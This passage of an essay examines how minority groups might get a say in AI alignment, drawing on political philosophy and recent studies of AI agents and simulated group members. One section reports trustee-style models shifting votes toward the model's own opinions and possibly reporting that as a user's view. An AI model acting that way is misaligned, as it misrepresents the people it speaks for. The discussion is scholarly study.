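In the imaginary faith, the council could fairly demand that the chatbot not describe its members as backward, because such descriptions would make it harder for them to take part in society as equals. It could not fairly demand that the chatbot tell the woman to obey. The 45 women who support the council complicate this. Fraser's test does not let a majority of women waive the equality of the rest, so some of the 45 will feel that outsiders are correcting their religion. The developer can reduce the insult by having the chatbot help any member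 argue for their position, including a woman who wants to defend the existing rule.

It is less clear whether Fraser's theory covers a chatbot's answers. Fraser says this kind of injustice comes from institutions, such as marriage laws or racial profiling by police, and not simply from other people's low opinions, so one rude answer about Sikhs would not qualify. But she counts informal customs as institutional patterns too, so a popular chatbot's answers could qualify if they changed how schools treat Sikh children.

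A developer also cannot give up on accuracy. A picture of a typical nurse can reasonably show a man, but a user who asks what share of nurses are women needs the true figure. Engelmann and Susser acknowledge that deliberately inaccurate portrayals may conflict with reliability and trust. Equal standing is better suited to deciding which true things a chatbot should emphasise and what it should show when no single answer is correct.

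### What is left of group input

If a group has no settled self-image, nobody can report it to a developer. Fraser also denies that a group has a right to be understood only in its own terms. These points weaken one common reason for asking groups about themselves. But there is still a need to ask, because Fraser thinks no formula can determine whether a practice keeps someone from taking part as an equal. People have to argue about that in public, and those the practice affects usually know most about it.

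Sikh delegates would then explain what happens to children when schools act on an answer about the kirpan, rather than certify that the answer matches Sikh identity. Other people could question them. Engelmann and Susser add that participation can expose choices that developers would otherwise present as technical, such as averaging out a disagreement. But they warn that participation can be tokenism when the company controls the process.

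This argument barely weakens an Indigenous people's claim to control a sacred story, because that claim does not depend on accuracy. The people does still need a legitimate way to make decisions about the story, which is a matter of authorisation.

### The cost of being asked

Explaining a minority to a company takes work, and often the company gets most of the benefit. Philosophers call it epistemic exploitation when one group systematically benefits from another's knowledge and gives little in return. Wielinga and Buijsman mention universities that expect Black staff to spend extra time helping the institution handle diversity. In discussing AI, they draw on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who describes several ways that including people can wrong them.

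People on a panel may mainly help the company release its product more smoothly. The company may invite them and then dismiss what they say because they don't meet its standards of expertise. It may expect them to keep filling gaps in its knowledge that exist only because it left these people out before, which Pohlhaus compares to expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. Or it may demand proof that they can't give. When people of colour describe small everyday slights, for example, listeners may ask them to prove that each one was not a misunderstanding.

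Repeated research can also weaken a community's trust. Van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced*, describe a year and a half of work on AI and public safety with residents of Lombardijen, a neighbourhood in Rotterdam. Officials had long neglected it and called it a problem district, yet many researchers had studied it. Many did "drive-by" research, collecting data and then leaving, often without benefiting residents. Residents became alienated from universities and government, so public discussion of AI often missed what they knew. Van Iersel and colleagues report only modest successes in changing this.

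AI companies could quickly create the same problem. If ten developers each consult the same Sikh organisation about two new models a year, it will receive 20 requests, many of them about the kirpan. In a related objection to democratising AI, Himmelreich argues that the most marginalised people have the least time and money to take part.

Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a developer can pay participants, take them seriously and have its own staff learn about the group first, so that participants don't have to explain everything from the beginning. With fair pay, they argue, the work is no more exploitative than other paid labour. If some of the people affected can't take part, perhaps because they are too ill to work, the developer should find another way to learn what they need. It is also unfair to ask people to participate if their participation can't have any effect.

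These are good answers to the complaint about unpaid work. Pay does less to prevent consultation for show, because a company can pay people well and still ignore them. Telling groups in advance which decisions are still open would help more, because an organisation with little time could then turn down a meeting that won't change anything. With a group's permission, developers could also share what it has already told them instead of asking again.

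### AI agents that speak for real people

An AI agent could attend meetings that a person has no time for. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 746 Americans. Participants divided a budget among four priorities on an AI topic, such as limits on government surveillance and consent rules for the use of personal data. Each tried three methods. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

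On average, participants rated their satisfaction with the direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with the agent at 6.9 and with the single system at 6.1. They generally thought the agent had represented their opinions accurately, and they rated it about as fair as speaking for themselves. But most preferred to take part directly, and participants changed their budgets somewhat less when the agent spoke for them. That matters most for groups that have not yet worked out their interests.

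The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions in which agents spoke for simulated people. An agent moved the final budget closer to its person's wishes if it was told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later had more influence, and so did those running on Claude Opus 5. A minority whose members asked their agents to be brief and polite could lose for that reason alone. A developer could give every agent the same model and speaking limits, but people would still instruct their agents differently.

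In the main experiment, these agents at least had instructions from a real person. But each represented only one individual, so a thousand such agents would be outvoted just as the people behind them would be. The other speakers were also simulated, so the experiment can't show how well a minority's agents would do against those of a real majority. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

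### Simulated members of a group

Telling a model to answer as a member of some group, without interviewing anyone, is cheaper still. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as a member of each of ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives. They compared simply instructing the model to play a group member with training it on posts from online forums for that group.

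The instructed model showed too little disagreement within groups and often gave one stereotypical answer. The trained versions came closer to each group's real answers overall but often exaggerated how much its members disagreed. In the imaginary faith, either error would hide the 55 to 45 split among women.

Both methods also failed to capture how answers go together. In real surveys, for example, groups that put more weight on family may also show more respect for authority. These patterns had a correlation of 0.999 between two random halves of the real respondents. The correlation with the real patterns was only 0.16 for the instructed model and 0.09 for the trained versions. The model was Phi-3 Mini, a small system from 2024, so these results may not apply to today's best models. But they show that a simulation can get each answer roughly right and still misrepresent how a group thinks.

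An AI representative can also act as a delegate or a trustee. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested both roles with 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good each option would be for that person in the short and long term, from 0 to 100, and combined the two:

*U* = *α* × short-term value + (1 − *α*) × long-term value

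Suppose the model gives "yes" a short-term value of 40 and a long-term value of 80, and gives "no" 70 and 50. If *α*, the weight on the short-term value, is 0.8, "no" wins by 66 to 48. If *α* is 0.2, "yes" wins by 72 to 54. The person's vote therefore depends on the model's estimates of what is good for them and on a weight someone else chose.

The trustees moved towards expert opinion on questions where experts broadly agree, such as reducing carbon emissions, and on contested questions towards the opinion the model gave when it was not representing anyone. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% among delegates to 92% among trustees that emphasised the long term. The changes were greatest for Republican and low-income voters. All the voters were synthetic and the models are now old, but a newer model that judges people's interests by its own opinions would have the same fault.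 If asked to act in the interests of a conservative woman in the divided faith, it might vote for reform and report that as her view.

Simulated members also can't give the group's consent or hold a developer to account, however accurate they become. They could still help find disagreements to put to real members. An agent that takes instructions from real people could do more. For example, it could answer routine questions for an organisation that gets 20 requests a year, as long as somebody there checks its answers before a developer relies on them.

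## Equal treatment, and other ways to protect minorities

A critic could accept that surveys often lose small groups' views and still oppose giving those groups their own say. The equality argument has three premises: people matter morally in their own right, while groups matter only because of the people in them; giving some people more influence over a shared rule leaves less for others; and people are moral equals. A developer should therefore count each person's answer once.

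Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 people, ten of them Sikhs, and counts each Sikh's answers ten times. The total rises to 1,090 votes, so the share held by each of the other 990 people falls from 0.1% to about 0.092%. The loss is small, but the developer owes them a reason for it. One of them may belong to a poorer and less popular faith that nobody thought to include among the groups given extra weight.

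### Barry's case for a single status

The political philosopher Brian Barry made a well-known argument of this kind about states in *Culture and Equality* (2001). According to Mitnick's *Liberalism and Membership*, Barry wanted "only one status of citizen", with the same legal and political rights for all. This idea of citizenship grew out of Europe's wars of religion. Barry thought it had largely ended those wars by making religion a private matter, and he saw no reason why it could not work for cultural differences today.

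Barry also expected group-based politics to reward whichever groups organise best. He described a national committee that coordinates lobbying for the Amish, who are known for living apart from modern society, and credited them with a large share of the religious exemptions in American law. A developer that invited proposals from groups could have the same problem, hearing first from faiths with lawyers and press officers. This is a serious objection to waiting for groups to come forward, but a weaker one to finding the groups that surveys miss and paying for them to meet.

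UMass Boston's *Barry's criticisms of Multiculturalism* (2014) explains that Barry considered extreme economic inequality a much more serious problem than a lack of cultural recognition. He also accepted that affirmative action could be legitimate, but he denied that unequal results are unjust in themselves, since groups may want different things. For example, many Sikhs in Britain work in construction, and this need not be a sign of discrimination. By the same reasoning, the lack of a specifically Sikh principle in a model's constitution doesn't prove that anyone excluded Sikhs. But if a language requirement had kept them out of the survey, Barry could consistently support recruiting more of them, because that would restore an equal chance to take part.

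### Whether groups have to matter in themselves

Supporters of group-specific input can accept that only persons matter in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* distinguishes rights that a group holds as a body, such as a nation's right to govern itself, from rights that each member holds, such as an Indigenous person's right to fish in certain waters. Barry similarly noted that Sikhs individually use the exemption that lets them ride motorcycles in turbans. Extra votes for Sikhs would also belong to individuals. But the right to permit the retelling of a sacred story belongs to the group, because no single member can give that permission.

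Some philosophers go further and give groups a moral standing of their own. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can form beliefs, make decisions and keep its obligations, and so counts as a person with some rights, though fewer than a human has. A Sikh organisation might meet that standard, but Sikhs in general would not, because they have no way to make decisions together. Dwight Newman requires only that a group have interests of its own, a standard that many more groups, including hockey teams, would meet.

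Group rights don't depend on these theories. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, argues that some group rights can't be reduced to individual rights, even though the interests of individuals ultimately justify them. This leaves open which groups qualify. *Group rights and shared interests* points out that if a shared interest is all that unites a group, stamp collectors and nations are on a par. Something else, such as disadvantage or a claim to self-government, has to explain why Sikhs or a First Nation can ask for more than stamp collectors.

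### Equal weight and equal consideration

When some people get more voting power, others have less influence. This is much less true when Sikhs get a forum to prepare a proposal, or when there is a duty to answer that proposal. Both take staff time, which is limited, but everyone else's vote still counts for as much as before.

People's moral equality is also not enough to show that they should have equal votes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished giving people equal treatment from treating them as equals. A parent with one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable, would not show equal concern by tossing a coin. Treating people as equals means taking their interests equally seriously, which can require doing more for those with more at stake. What a chatbot says about the kirpan will make no difference to most survey respondents,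 but it might affect whether a school calls the police about a Sikh child.

Barry's supporters could reply that a developer should then give extra weight to people with a lot at stake, whatever their group. A Sikh who has never worn a kirpan may have less at stake than a teacher who has to enforce the school's rules. Weighting people by their stake is right in principle, but the developer can't measure each person's stake, and people would exaggerate theirs if it earned them more votes. Group membership is a rough guide to who has a lot at stake, good enough for deciding whom to ask but too rough to justify giving anyone extra votes.

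Democracies sometimes accept unequal votes. Changing the Swiss constitution takes a majority of the cantons as well as a majority of voters. California has nearly 70 times as many people as Wyoming, but each state elects two US senators. Hardly anyone infers that people in Wyoming matter more than Californians, though many Americans think the Senate is unfair. Federations give this extra weight to political communities, often as a condition of joining, and it doesn't help a minority scattered across large states. Federations are therefore a better precedent for an Indigenous people with its own government than for Sikhs.

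Mitnick has a different objection to Barry. In an earlier book, Barry wrote that people who cannot express their religion have a gap in their lives that nothing else can fill, yet he denied that justice requires exempting religious practices from general laws. Reasonable people will never all agree that a particular practice is valuable, so Barry would leave the matter to a fair democratic procedure. In effect, the majority would decide whether a minority could follow its religion when the law conflicted with it. Times Higher Education's *Discord on the road to harmony* describes other critics who object to the burdens that Barry's theory places on cultural minorities, or accuse him of attacking a caricature of multiculturalism.

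Anyone who rejects group-specific input therefore needs another way to protect minorities. The main options are fixed rights, expert judgement and models that offer more than one view. Suppose a Sikh organisation complains that when people ask a chatbot about Sikhs, it soon brings up daggers and the separatist violence of the 1980s. Each statement in the chatbot's answers is true, and very few of the people who read them are Sikh.

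### Rights that no vote can override

Caputo bases his proposal for higher-ranking principles on Dworkin's account of how judges should decide cases. A judge first discards any interpretation that fits past decisions badly, then chooses the one that puts the law in its best moral light. When choosing, the judge may find that justice, meaning what is right in principle, conflicts with fairness, which Caputo takes to mean the moral views of the community. Dworkin thought political decisions should mainly respect majority opinion, but much less so, or not at all, when serious constitutional rights are at stake.

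A model could follow a similar order. Ordinary principles, perhaps chosen in a public survey, would guide most of its answers. Higher principles would set out when it must override majority opinion, for instance to protect a minority. Caputo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how best to train a model to do this. Developers could mark some principles as special, but they would need to test whether the model put those first.

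Rights can protect people whom nobody surveyed. A Sikh has the same rights however few Sikhs there are, and a group doesn't have to organise to benefit, which avoids Barry's worry about lobbying. A rule against demeaning people for their religion would prevent slurs against Sikhs even if most of the public saw nothing wrong with such slurs.

It might not help with the organisation's complaint, though, because a true sentence about the 1980s is not a slur. A broader right against hurtful descriptions would go too far. After the uproar over Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh argued that free speech must be balanced against the dignity of individuals and groups. Barry replied that society owes people the chance to change their minds about religion, which they can hardly do without hearing criticism of it. A chatbot that never said anything unwelcome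 about a faith would be useless to a member with doubts.

A right to equal treatment looks more promising. Some Scots wear a small knife, the sgian-dubh, with Highland dress. If a chatbot calls that knife part of a national costume but calls the Sikh kirpan a weapon, the developer can see the problem without consulting any Sikhs. *Justice After Identity* suggests a more general test. Researchers describe invented peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, then check whether the model's judgements change when they substitute the names of real groups.

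The chatbot could mention past violence equally often when people ask about Sikhs and about Christians, and still do Sikhs more harm. Most of its users know many other things about Christians, but some know almost nothing else about Sikhs. *Justice After Identity* argues more generally that identical treatment can perpetuate unequal starting conditions. Somebody has to decide which cases are comparable and when a difference in circumstances matters, and Sikhs will know some of the relevant facts better than a developer's staff.

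Rights also depend on who interprets them. In 1972, as Mitnick recounts, the US Supreme Court weighed the religious freedom of Amish parents against the state's interest in education, and let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. In 1990, although the wording of the First Amendment had not changed, the court rejected this kind of balancing in a case about the ritual use of peyote and held that general laws could incidentally burden religion.

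People can use broad moral principles to justify terrible decisions. Caputo discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended compulsory sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare. Sunstein prefers to reason from one concrete case to the next, because people can often agree on a result without agreeing on the deepest reasons for it.

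Caputo would therefore attach examples to a model's principles. Researchers at the University of Washington have begun to build a collection of cases for this purpose. Legal experts identified details that affected how an AI system should respond, such as the user's location or whether a vulnerable person was involved. A language model then varied those details to create new cases, and members of the public judged possible responses. Caputo suggests that people who choose a model's principles could also decide how those principles apply to sample cases. If people who started from different principles reached the same result, the model could treat it as a precedent.

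This would make a right against slanted descriptions much clearer if somebody submitted a case about Sikhs, and Sikhs are the people most likely to do so. But if the general public then decided the case, Sikhs could be outvoted as before.

Finally, somebody has to write the rights. Amending the US Constitution requires such wide support that many minority groups would probably have to approve. By contrast, a developer that writes the rights in its own model constitution can change them before releasing the next model, and will be able to do so until somebody outside the company can enforce them.

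### Leaving it to experts

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares democratic alignment, in which the people affected choose an AI system's values, with "epistocratic" alignment, which defers to moral theories or to experts in ethics. Both approaches can use the same training methods, since either the public or experts could write a model's constitution or supply the ratings for a reward model.

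Minorities have some reason to prefer experts to a majority vote. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim. If the whole town votes on whether the Muslims may build a mosque, the Muslims will probably lose. Masley also cites a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively, and is glad that the leading chatbots disagree with the positive view.

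Masley predicts that making models more representative of ordinary people would mostly make them more wrong or hateful. *Collective Constitutional AI* offers some evidence against this, since the model trained on the public's principles relied less on stereotypes than the one trained on Anthropic's own. But the public in that study chose general principles, and people can sincerely support fairness in general and still vote for a misleading description of a faith they know little about.

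Condorcet's jury theorem shows why a bigger vote might not help. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has only a 40% chance. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters rarely satisfy the theorem's assumptions of independence and competence. Competence is especially doubtful when people are judging a minority whose members they have hardly ever met. A panel of experts could also vote, and would benefit from the same effect if its members were more reliable.

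### Whether a vote can justify itself to the losers

One can argue for democratic alignment without assuming that the public knows best. Steingrüber and Baum, like Gabriel, start from the premise that people reasonably disagree about morality, including whether it has objectively correct answers. Experts therefore can't justify a model's values to everyone by proving them correct. Democratic alignment instead gives everyone affected a say, in the hope that this will justify the result even to people who disagree with it.

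The most promising version of the argument, in their view, is about coercion. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of somebody else's moral views. To show that democratic alignment is better than expert alignment for this reason, its supporters have to establish four claims:

- that a model's values can coerce the people who use it
- that this coercion would be unjustified
- that a democratic process could justify it
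- that experts could not prevent or justify it.

Steingrüber and Baum see problems with all four. They argue that the assistant does not coerce its user if the user can easily buy meat some other way, just as a vegan supermarket does not coerce its customers. And if people are as uncertain about morality as the argument assumes, it is hard to justify being so sure that coercion is wrong.

The claim that a democratic process could justify coercion matters most to minorities. Any such process needs rules, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject them. Sikhs could object to a vote in which they are ten people among 1,000, and repeating the vote on the same terms would not resolve their objection. If the process keeps only the values everyone can accept, the result may be too vague to guide a model. Once somebody adds detail, people who disagree with it again have to live with values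 they never accepted.

Taking part in a decision can make losing easier to accept, but it helps a group much less if that group keeps losing on questions about itself. Voting less often is not enough for experts to avoid this problem.

Experts can also defend their choices with a rule that Steingrüber and Baum mention, called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". They estimate how likely each moral view is to be correct, multiply this by how good each option would be on that view, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose they are 70% confident in a view that gives the chatbot's present description of Sikhs 6 points and a fuller description 5, and 30% confident in a view that gives them 0 and 8. The present description gets 4.2 points (0.7 × 6) and the fuller one gets 5.9 (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8).

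The fuller description wins even though the experts think it is probably the worse of the two, because so much is at stake if they are wrong. A majority vote among them could easily favor the present description. But the fuller description's win depends on numbers the experts supply. If they gave the second view a probability of 10%, the present description would win by 5.4 to 5.3.

Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could prevent coercion by ensuring that people can always choose among several differently aligned AI systems. This would help the person who wants to buy meat, but not Sikhs, whose complaint is about other people's chatbots. The chatbots' description may not even count as coercion, since it doesn't directly stop Sikhs from doing anything. The debate about coercion therefore doesn't address their complaint.

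### Who picks the experts

A historian of Sikhism would probably notice at once that the chatbot dwells on violence, and could correct it within a day. Such a review would give Sikhs real protection for very little effort. But a specialist in terrorism and a specialist in Sikh scripture might write quite different descriptions, both accurate, so whoever chooses between them decides much of what the chatbot will say.

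Choosing experts can be as divisive as holding a vote. In an interview that Masley quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, describes an ethics board that Google set up with nine outside members and no legal power to block a technology. One member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who had made disparaging remarks about gay and transgender people. Three other members resigned, then she left too, and the board collapsed within about a week. Gay and transgender people had good reason to object to her, but many conservatives could equally have asked who on the board would represent them without her.

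Masley suggests that developers might choose expert representatives of under-represented communities and let them determine some of a model's responses, which would bring back group-specific input. Steingrüber and Baum also favour a mixture of input from experts and the people affected. For example, the people affected could list the considerations that matter, and experts could add others or veto some. Sikhs could then explain what they find misleading about the description, and historians could check the facts.

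### Models that give more than one answer

A developer could also avoid imposing one answer on everyone. *Justice After Identity* warns that a single moderate answer can hide disagreement between people with incompatible values. A model could instead present several positions and explain the consequences of each. This protects minorities well on a question such as whether eating meat is wrong, because a view held by 2% of people can appear beside the most popular one.

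Presenting both views works less well when the question is about the minority itself. If a chatbot said that some people consider Sikhs dangerous while Sikhs disagree, it would present a suspicion as one of two respectable positions, and few people would want it to answer a question about Methodists that way.

The developer also has to decide how much space each view gets. *Justice After Identity* lists population, vulnerability, expertise, historical exclusion and equal representation as possible criteria, and concludes that no choice among them is neutral. If space depended on population, Sikhs' own account would almost disappear, as it could in a summary of public comments.

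A model may also present a minority's view badly, as models that simulate members of a group often do. A Sikh reader would probably notice, but most people asking about Sikhs would not.

A chatbot that adapts to each user lets people control the advice they get. But if it also adapted its description of Sikhs, someone who already distrusted them might get one that confirmed their distrust. To prevent this, the developer would have to set a limit on adaptation that applied to every user. And if only 5% of users changed the settings, the other 95% would get the company's default description.

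Masley would prefer communities with very different worldviews to have their own powerful models, none of which claims to speak for everyone. This suits people who want an assistant that shares their beliefs, but a Sikh model would mostly be used by Sikhs, so it would do little to affect how Sikhs are described to everyone else. Masley is content for the Taliban to have no influence over the big chatbots, because the Taliban can avoid those chatbots or build their own, but would reconsider if AI came to run all of society. Separate models protect minorities much less once nearly everyone relies on the same few systems.

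### A right to ask for corrections

Each of these alternatives works better if Sikhs can point out what is wrong with the description. *Justice After Identity* argues that the people affected must be able to correct how a model represents them and contest the weight it gives to different views. A developer could let anyone do this on the same terms. The Sikh organisation could submit a sample of the chatbot's answers about Sikhism, outside reviewers could compare them with answers about other faiths, and the developer could publish its decision.

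Barry would have little reason to object, because nobody would have special status or an extra vote. Organised groups would probably use the procedure most, so the developer would still need to look for problems that nobody had reported. An Indigenous people could use it, but only as one complainant among many, and the developer would still decide whether that people's sacred story stayed in the model.

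## Whether duties that states owe minorities also fall on AI developers

The developer could later withdraw fixed rights, expert review or a complaints procedure. Minorities would be safer if it had duties to them, as a state does. Young, Williams and Kymlicka base a state's duties to minorities on features of states, six of which matter most.

| A state | This helps to justify |
|---|---|
| has to conduct its business in some language and on some calendar | help for minorities who bear the cost |
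| can force people to obey | a say for everyone under its laws |
| is hard to leave | protection for people who have nowhere else to go |
| governs a definite population | a way to tell who is a minority |
| has past wrongs and treaties to answer for | redress and self-government |
| answers to courts and voters | rights that minorities can enforce |

These features matter in combination. A Catholic newspaper is not neutral about religion, but nobody has to read it, so few people think it owes Sikhs a column. If the government made every household read it, Sikhs would have a strong complaint. A developer might therefore share one of these features with a state without having any of the state's duties.

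### A default that favours the majority

In *Epistemic Subordination*, the legal scholars Gilad Abiri and Emanuel Towfigh argue that language models are far from neutral. A model learns mostly from internet text by people who write in English and have the education and access to publish online, so their assumptions become its defaults. Training spreads what the model learns across billions of numbers, and nobody can trace an answer to its source or remove the part that causes a bias. The model still contains minority ways of thinking, but only as departures from a norm that minorities did not help set.

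Abiri and Towfigh think a model is harder to challenge than a law. If an employer requires a diploma that the job doesn't need, and this shuts out one group, a court can strike down the requirement, but a biased model has no single requirement to strike down. It is also unclear whom to sue, because one company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third put it to use.

In one respect, a developer has more room to be fair than a state does. A government office has to choose one or a few languages, while a chatbot can answer each person in their own. But the chatbot still can't avoid having some defaults. When a parent asks about a kirpan, it has to say first either that the kirpan is an article of Sikh faith or that it is a blade, and most people will never ask it to reverse the order.

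### Whether alignment can change the default

Abiri and Towfigh also claim that alignment changes a model's output but not its underlying knowledge. If so, giving minorities a say in alignment would achieve little, and the law would have to regulate how companies build models before aligning them. Their main example is Gemini, which produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers after Google instructed it to show diverse people. This shows that a crude instruction can misfire, but careful training might work better.

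The claim is too broad as a description of the technology. Instructions and filters leave the underlying model unchanged, but training on human ratings or a constitution changes the same billions of numbers as the model's first stage of training did.

Abiri and Towfigh are right that alignment can't supply knowledge a model never acquired. If a model was trained on very little Yoruba text, ranking its answers won't teach it the language. They cite a 2025 test in which even the best models scored about 24 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. If newer models have narrowed the gap, it would be mainly because they were trained on more or better text.

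Some evidence also suggests that alignment can hide a bias without removing it. Abiri and Towfigh cite a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in which language models associated African American English with words such as "dirty" and "lazy". Hofmann's team also found that training on human feedback improved what the models openly said about Black people but did not remove their prejudice against the dialect. A developer that tested only what its model openly said about Black people would have missed this prejudice.

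On the other side, in *Collective Constitutional AI*, the model trained on the public's principles relied less on stereotypes than the model trained on Anthropic's. Abiri and Towfigh's list of feasible remedies also weakens their claim. It includes an alignment method that preserves the range of people's values instead of taking a majority vote, extra training data checked by members of Indian language communities, and small community models that a general model can consult. All three leave the original training on internet text unchanged.

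On the available evidence, alignment can change how a model handles subjects it already knows about. It is less reliable at removing associations that the model never states, and it can do little about gaps in the model's knowledge. People have written plenty about kirpans in English, so Sikhs could gain a good deal from a say in the rules. Speakers of a language with little written text would gain more from help with data, if they wanted a model to learn their language at all.

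### Coercion and the chance to leave

A common reason for giving everyone under a state's laws a say is that the state can fine or imprison people who disobey, which chatbots can't do. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues that the case for more public participation in AI is weak because AI does not need the kind of legitimacy a state needs.

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) set out Himmelreich's argument in *Beyond Participatory AI* in order to answer it. Participation is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. One justification would be that AI coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or draws them into a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich denies that AI does any of this beyond what institutions already do.

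Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces people in a broader sense, because medicine, finance and the courts now rely on it so heavily that nobody in a modern society can opt out. This stretches the word "coerce", since people can't opt out of electricity either, and few would say that the power company coerces them. But dependence can create duties even without coercion. Many countries require power companies to supply everyone on fair terms, without treating them as governments.

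How much people depend on a few AI models is determined partly by how much the models differ. Suppose a parent tries three chatbots, each with a 30% chance of describing kirpans misleadingly. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that all three mislead the parent is about 3% (0.3^3). If they all learned the same fault from the same internet text, the chance is 30%, and switching chatbots doesn't help. Researchers could test whether models share faults by asking the leading ones about minorities in many different wordings and counting how often they get the same questions wrong.

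It also depends on what a user loses by leaving. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, notes that people who use an assistant for months build up shared information, personal settings and sometimes an emotional attachment. In a survey Lange cites, active users of an AI companion rated themselves as closer to it than to their closest human friend. After an update changed the companion's behaviour without warning, the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose roughly fivefold. Few people are that attached to a general chatbot, but many would hesitate to start again with a new one.

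A citizen can at least try to emigrate, but the Sikh child in the kirpan case can't escape the chatbot's influence by leaving it, because the child isn't the one using it. However, a law banning kirpans would apply to every Sikh pupil at once, and a chatbot's advice would not. The child's position gives the developer a good reason to take care, but that reason is much weaker than a state's reason for giving people a vote.

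### A majority in one country and a minority next door

A state's minorities are minorities within its own population. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects minorities in the states where they exist. In 1993, the committee that hears complaints under the treaty decided that English speakers in Quebec were not a minority under its terms, because most people in Canada as a whole speak English. An AI model has no population of its own by which to judge who is a minority.

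Suppose one model serves Hungary and Slovakia. Nearly all of Hungary's roughly 9.5 million people speak Hungarian, as do roughly 450,000 of Slovakia's approximately 5.4 million. Hungarian speakers are about 8% of Slovakia's population but about two thirds of the two countries' combined population. Hungarians and Slovaks together are fewer than one in 500 of the model's potential users worldwide.

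A Slovak shop owner asks a chatbot whether to stop two employees from speaking Hungarian to each other. If the developer pooled votes from Slovakia and Hungary, Hungarian speakers could easily outvote Slovak speakers, and the result might suit the employees. But the same vote could also decide how employers in Hungary should treat Slovak speakers, who are a small minority there.

A forum for Hungarian speakers would not solve the problem. If the developer recruited 200 of them at random from Hungary and Slovakia, only about nine would live in Slovakia. The rest would live in Hungary, where Hungarian speakers need no protection, and could not describe what it is like to speak the language at work when the boss objects. The developer would have to recruit Hungarian speakers in Slovakia specifically.

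For the shop owner's question, the developer could write a rule that names no group, such as one requiring the model to consider the interests of people whose language is in the minority where they live. This would protect Hungarian speakers in Slovakia and Slovak speakers in Hungary. Such a rule is harder to apply to a question about history. Under the Treaty of Trianon in 1920, Hungary lost about two thirds of its territory, including what is now southern Slovakia. If the model judged the treaty differently depending on where the user lived, each majority would get an answer that matched what it already believed. A single account would have to satisfy people on both sides of the border, and Hungarians in Slovakia might disagree with both governments.

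Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who should take part in a decision. One solution is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects, and another is to include only people who have to obey it. Almost nobody has to obey a chatbot, so including only those people would leave the decision with the developer. Including everyone affected is more useful here, because different people can then take part in different questions. The shop owner's question affects Hungarian speakers in Slovakia much more than those in Hungary, while an account of the treaty matters in both countries. But a rule about honesty affects nearly every user, so including everyone affected doesn't narrow down who should help write it.

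Whole countries can also be minorities among a model's users. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) reports concerns that a few rich states dominate AI standard-setting, and that this may amount to "digital colonialism". A developer that consulted only the recognised minorities of its home country would not address these concerns. The case for giving a group a fixed share of votes or seats is weak when the population has no clear boundary, but a group can still claim a say in specific answers that affect it.

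### Past wrongs and treaties

Today's AI developers did not exist when states seized Indigenous land or signed treaties. They never took power over Indigenous peoples, so they can't owe those peoples self-government. An Indigenous people's treaty with Canada binds Canada, and an AI company does not become a party to it by selling its products there.

Even so, a developer may have acquired something that others took wrongfully. A museum that finds a looted mask in its collection has a reason to return it, even if it bought the mask in good faith. A developer whose model learned a sacred story from an anthropologist's book is in a similar position. Its duty covers only that story and perhaps other material from the same source, so it owes much less than a state owes for generations of misrule.

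A developer can also take on duties by making promises. If it tells a people that it will keep certain recordings out of its next model, they can expect it to do so, whether or not there was a wrong to repair. Such a promise is the closest thing a developer has to a treaty, but it protects the people much better if they can check whether the developer has kept it.

### Courts and voters

In 1943, Jehovah's Witnesses won a US Supreme Court ruling that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. The court said that a bill of rights was meant to put certain subjects "beyond the reach of majorities". Caputo cites the case to show that a collectively written AI constitution lacks a court with the power to overrule the majority. The families could go to such a court, so they did not have to persuade most voters.

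*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people see authority as legitimate when it appears to have reasons, identifiable authors and a duty to answer for what it does. Private companies now set rules for speech, visibility and access, often outside the institutions whose authority people recognise in this way. A model constitution can meet the first two conditions, as Anthropic's does by giving its reasons and naming its main authors. But a Sikh who thinks it leaves too much room for a bad answer about kirpans can't vote those authors out or ask a court to strike down a paragraph.

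Minorities may lose some protection even where courts do have power. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from the idea that judges review laws partly to protect minorities from the legislature. It warns that gaps in this protection could widen as governments leave more decisions to private contractors, use AI to predict people's behaviour and automate decisions officials used to make. For example, if a school district buys a system that decides which reports of weapons to investigate, the company may have made the choice that harms Sikh pupils, but constitutional limits mainly bind the district.

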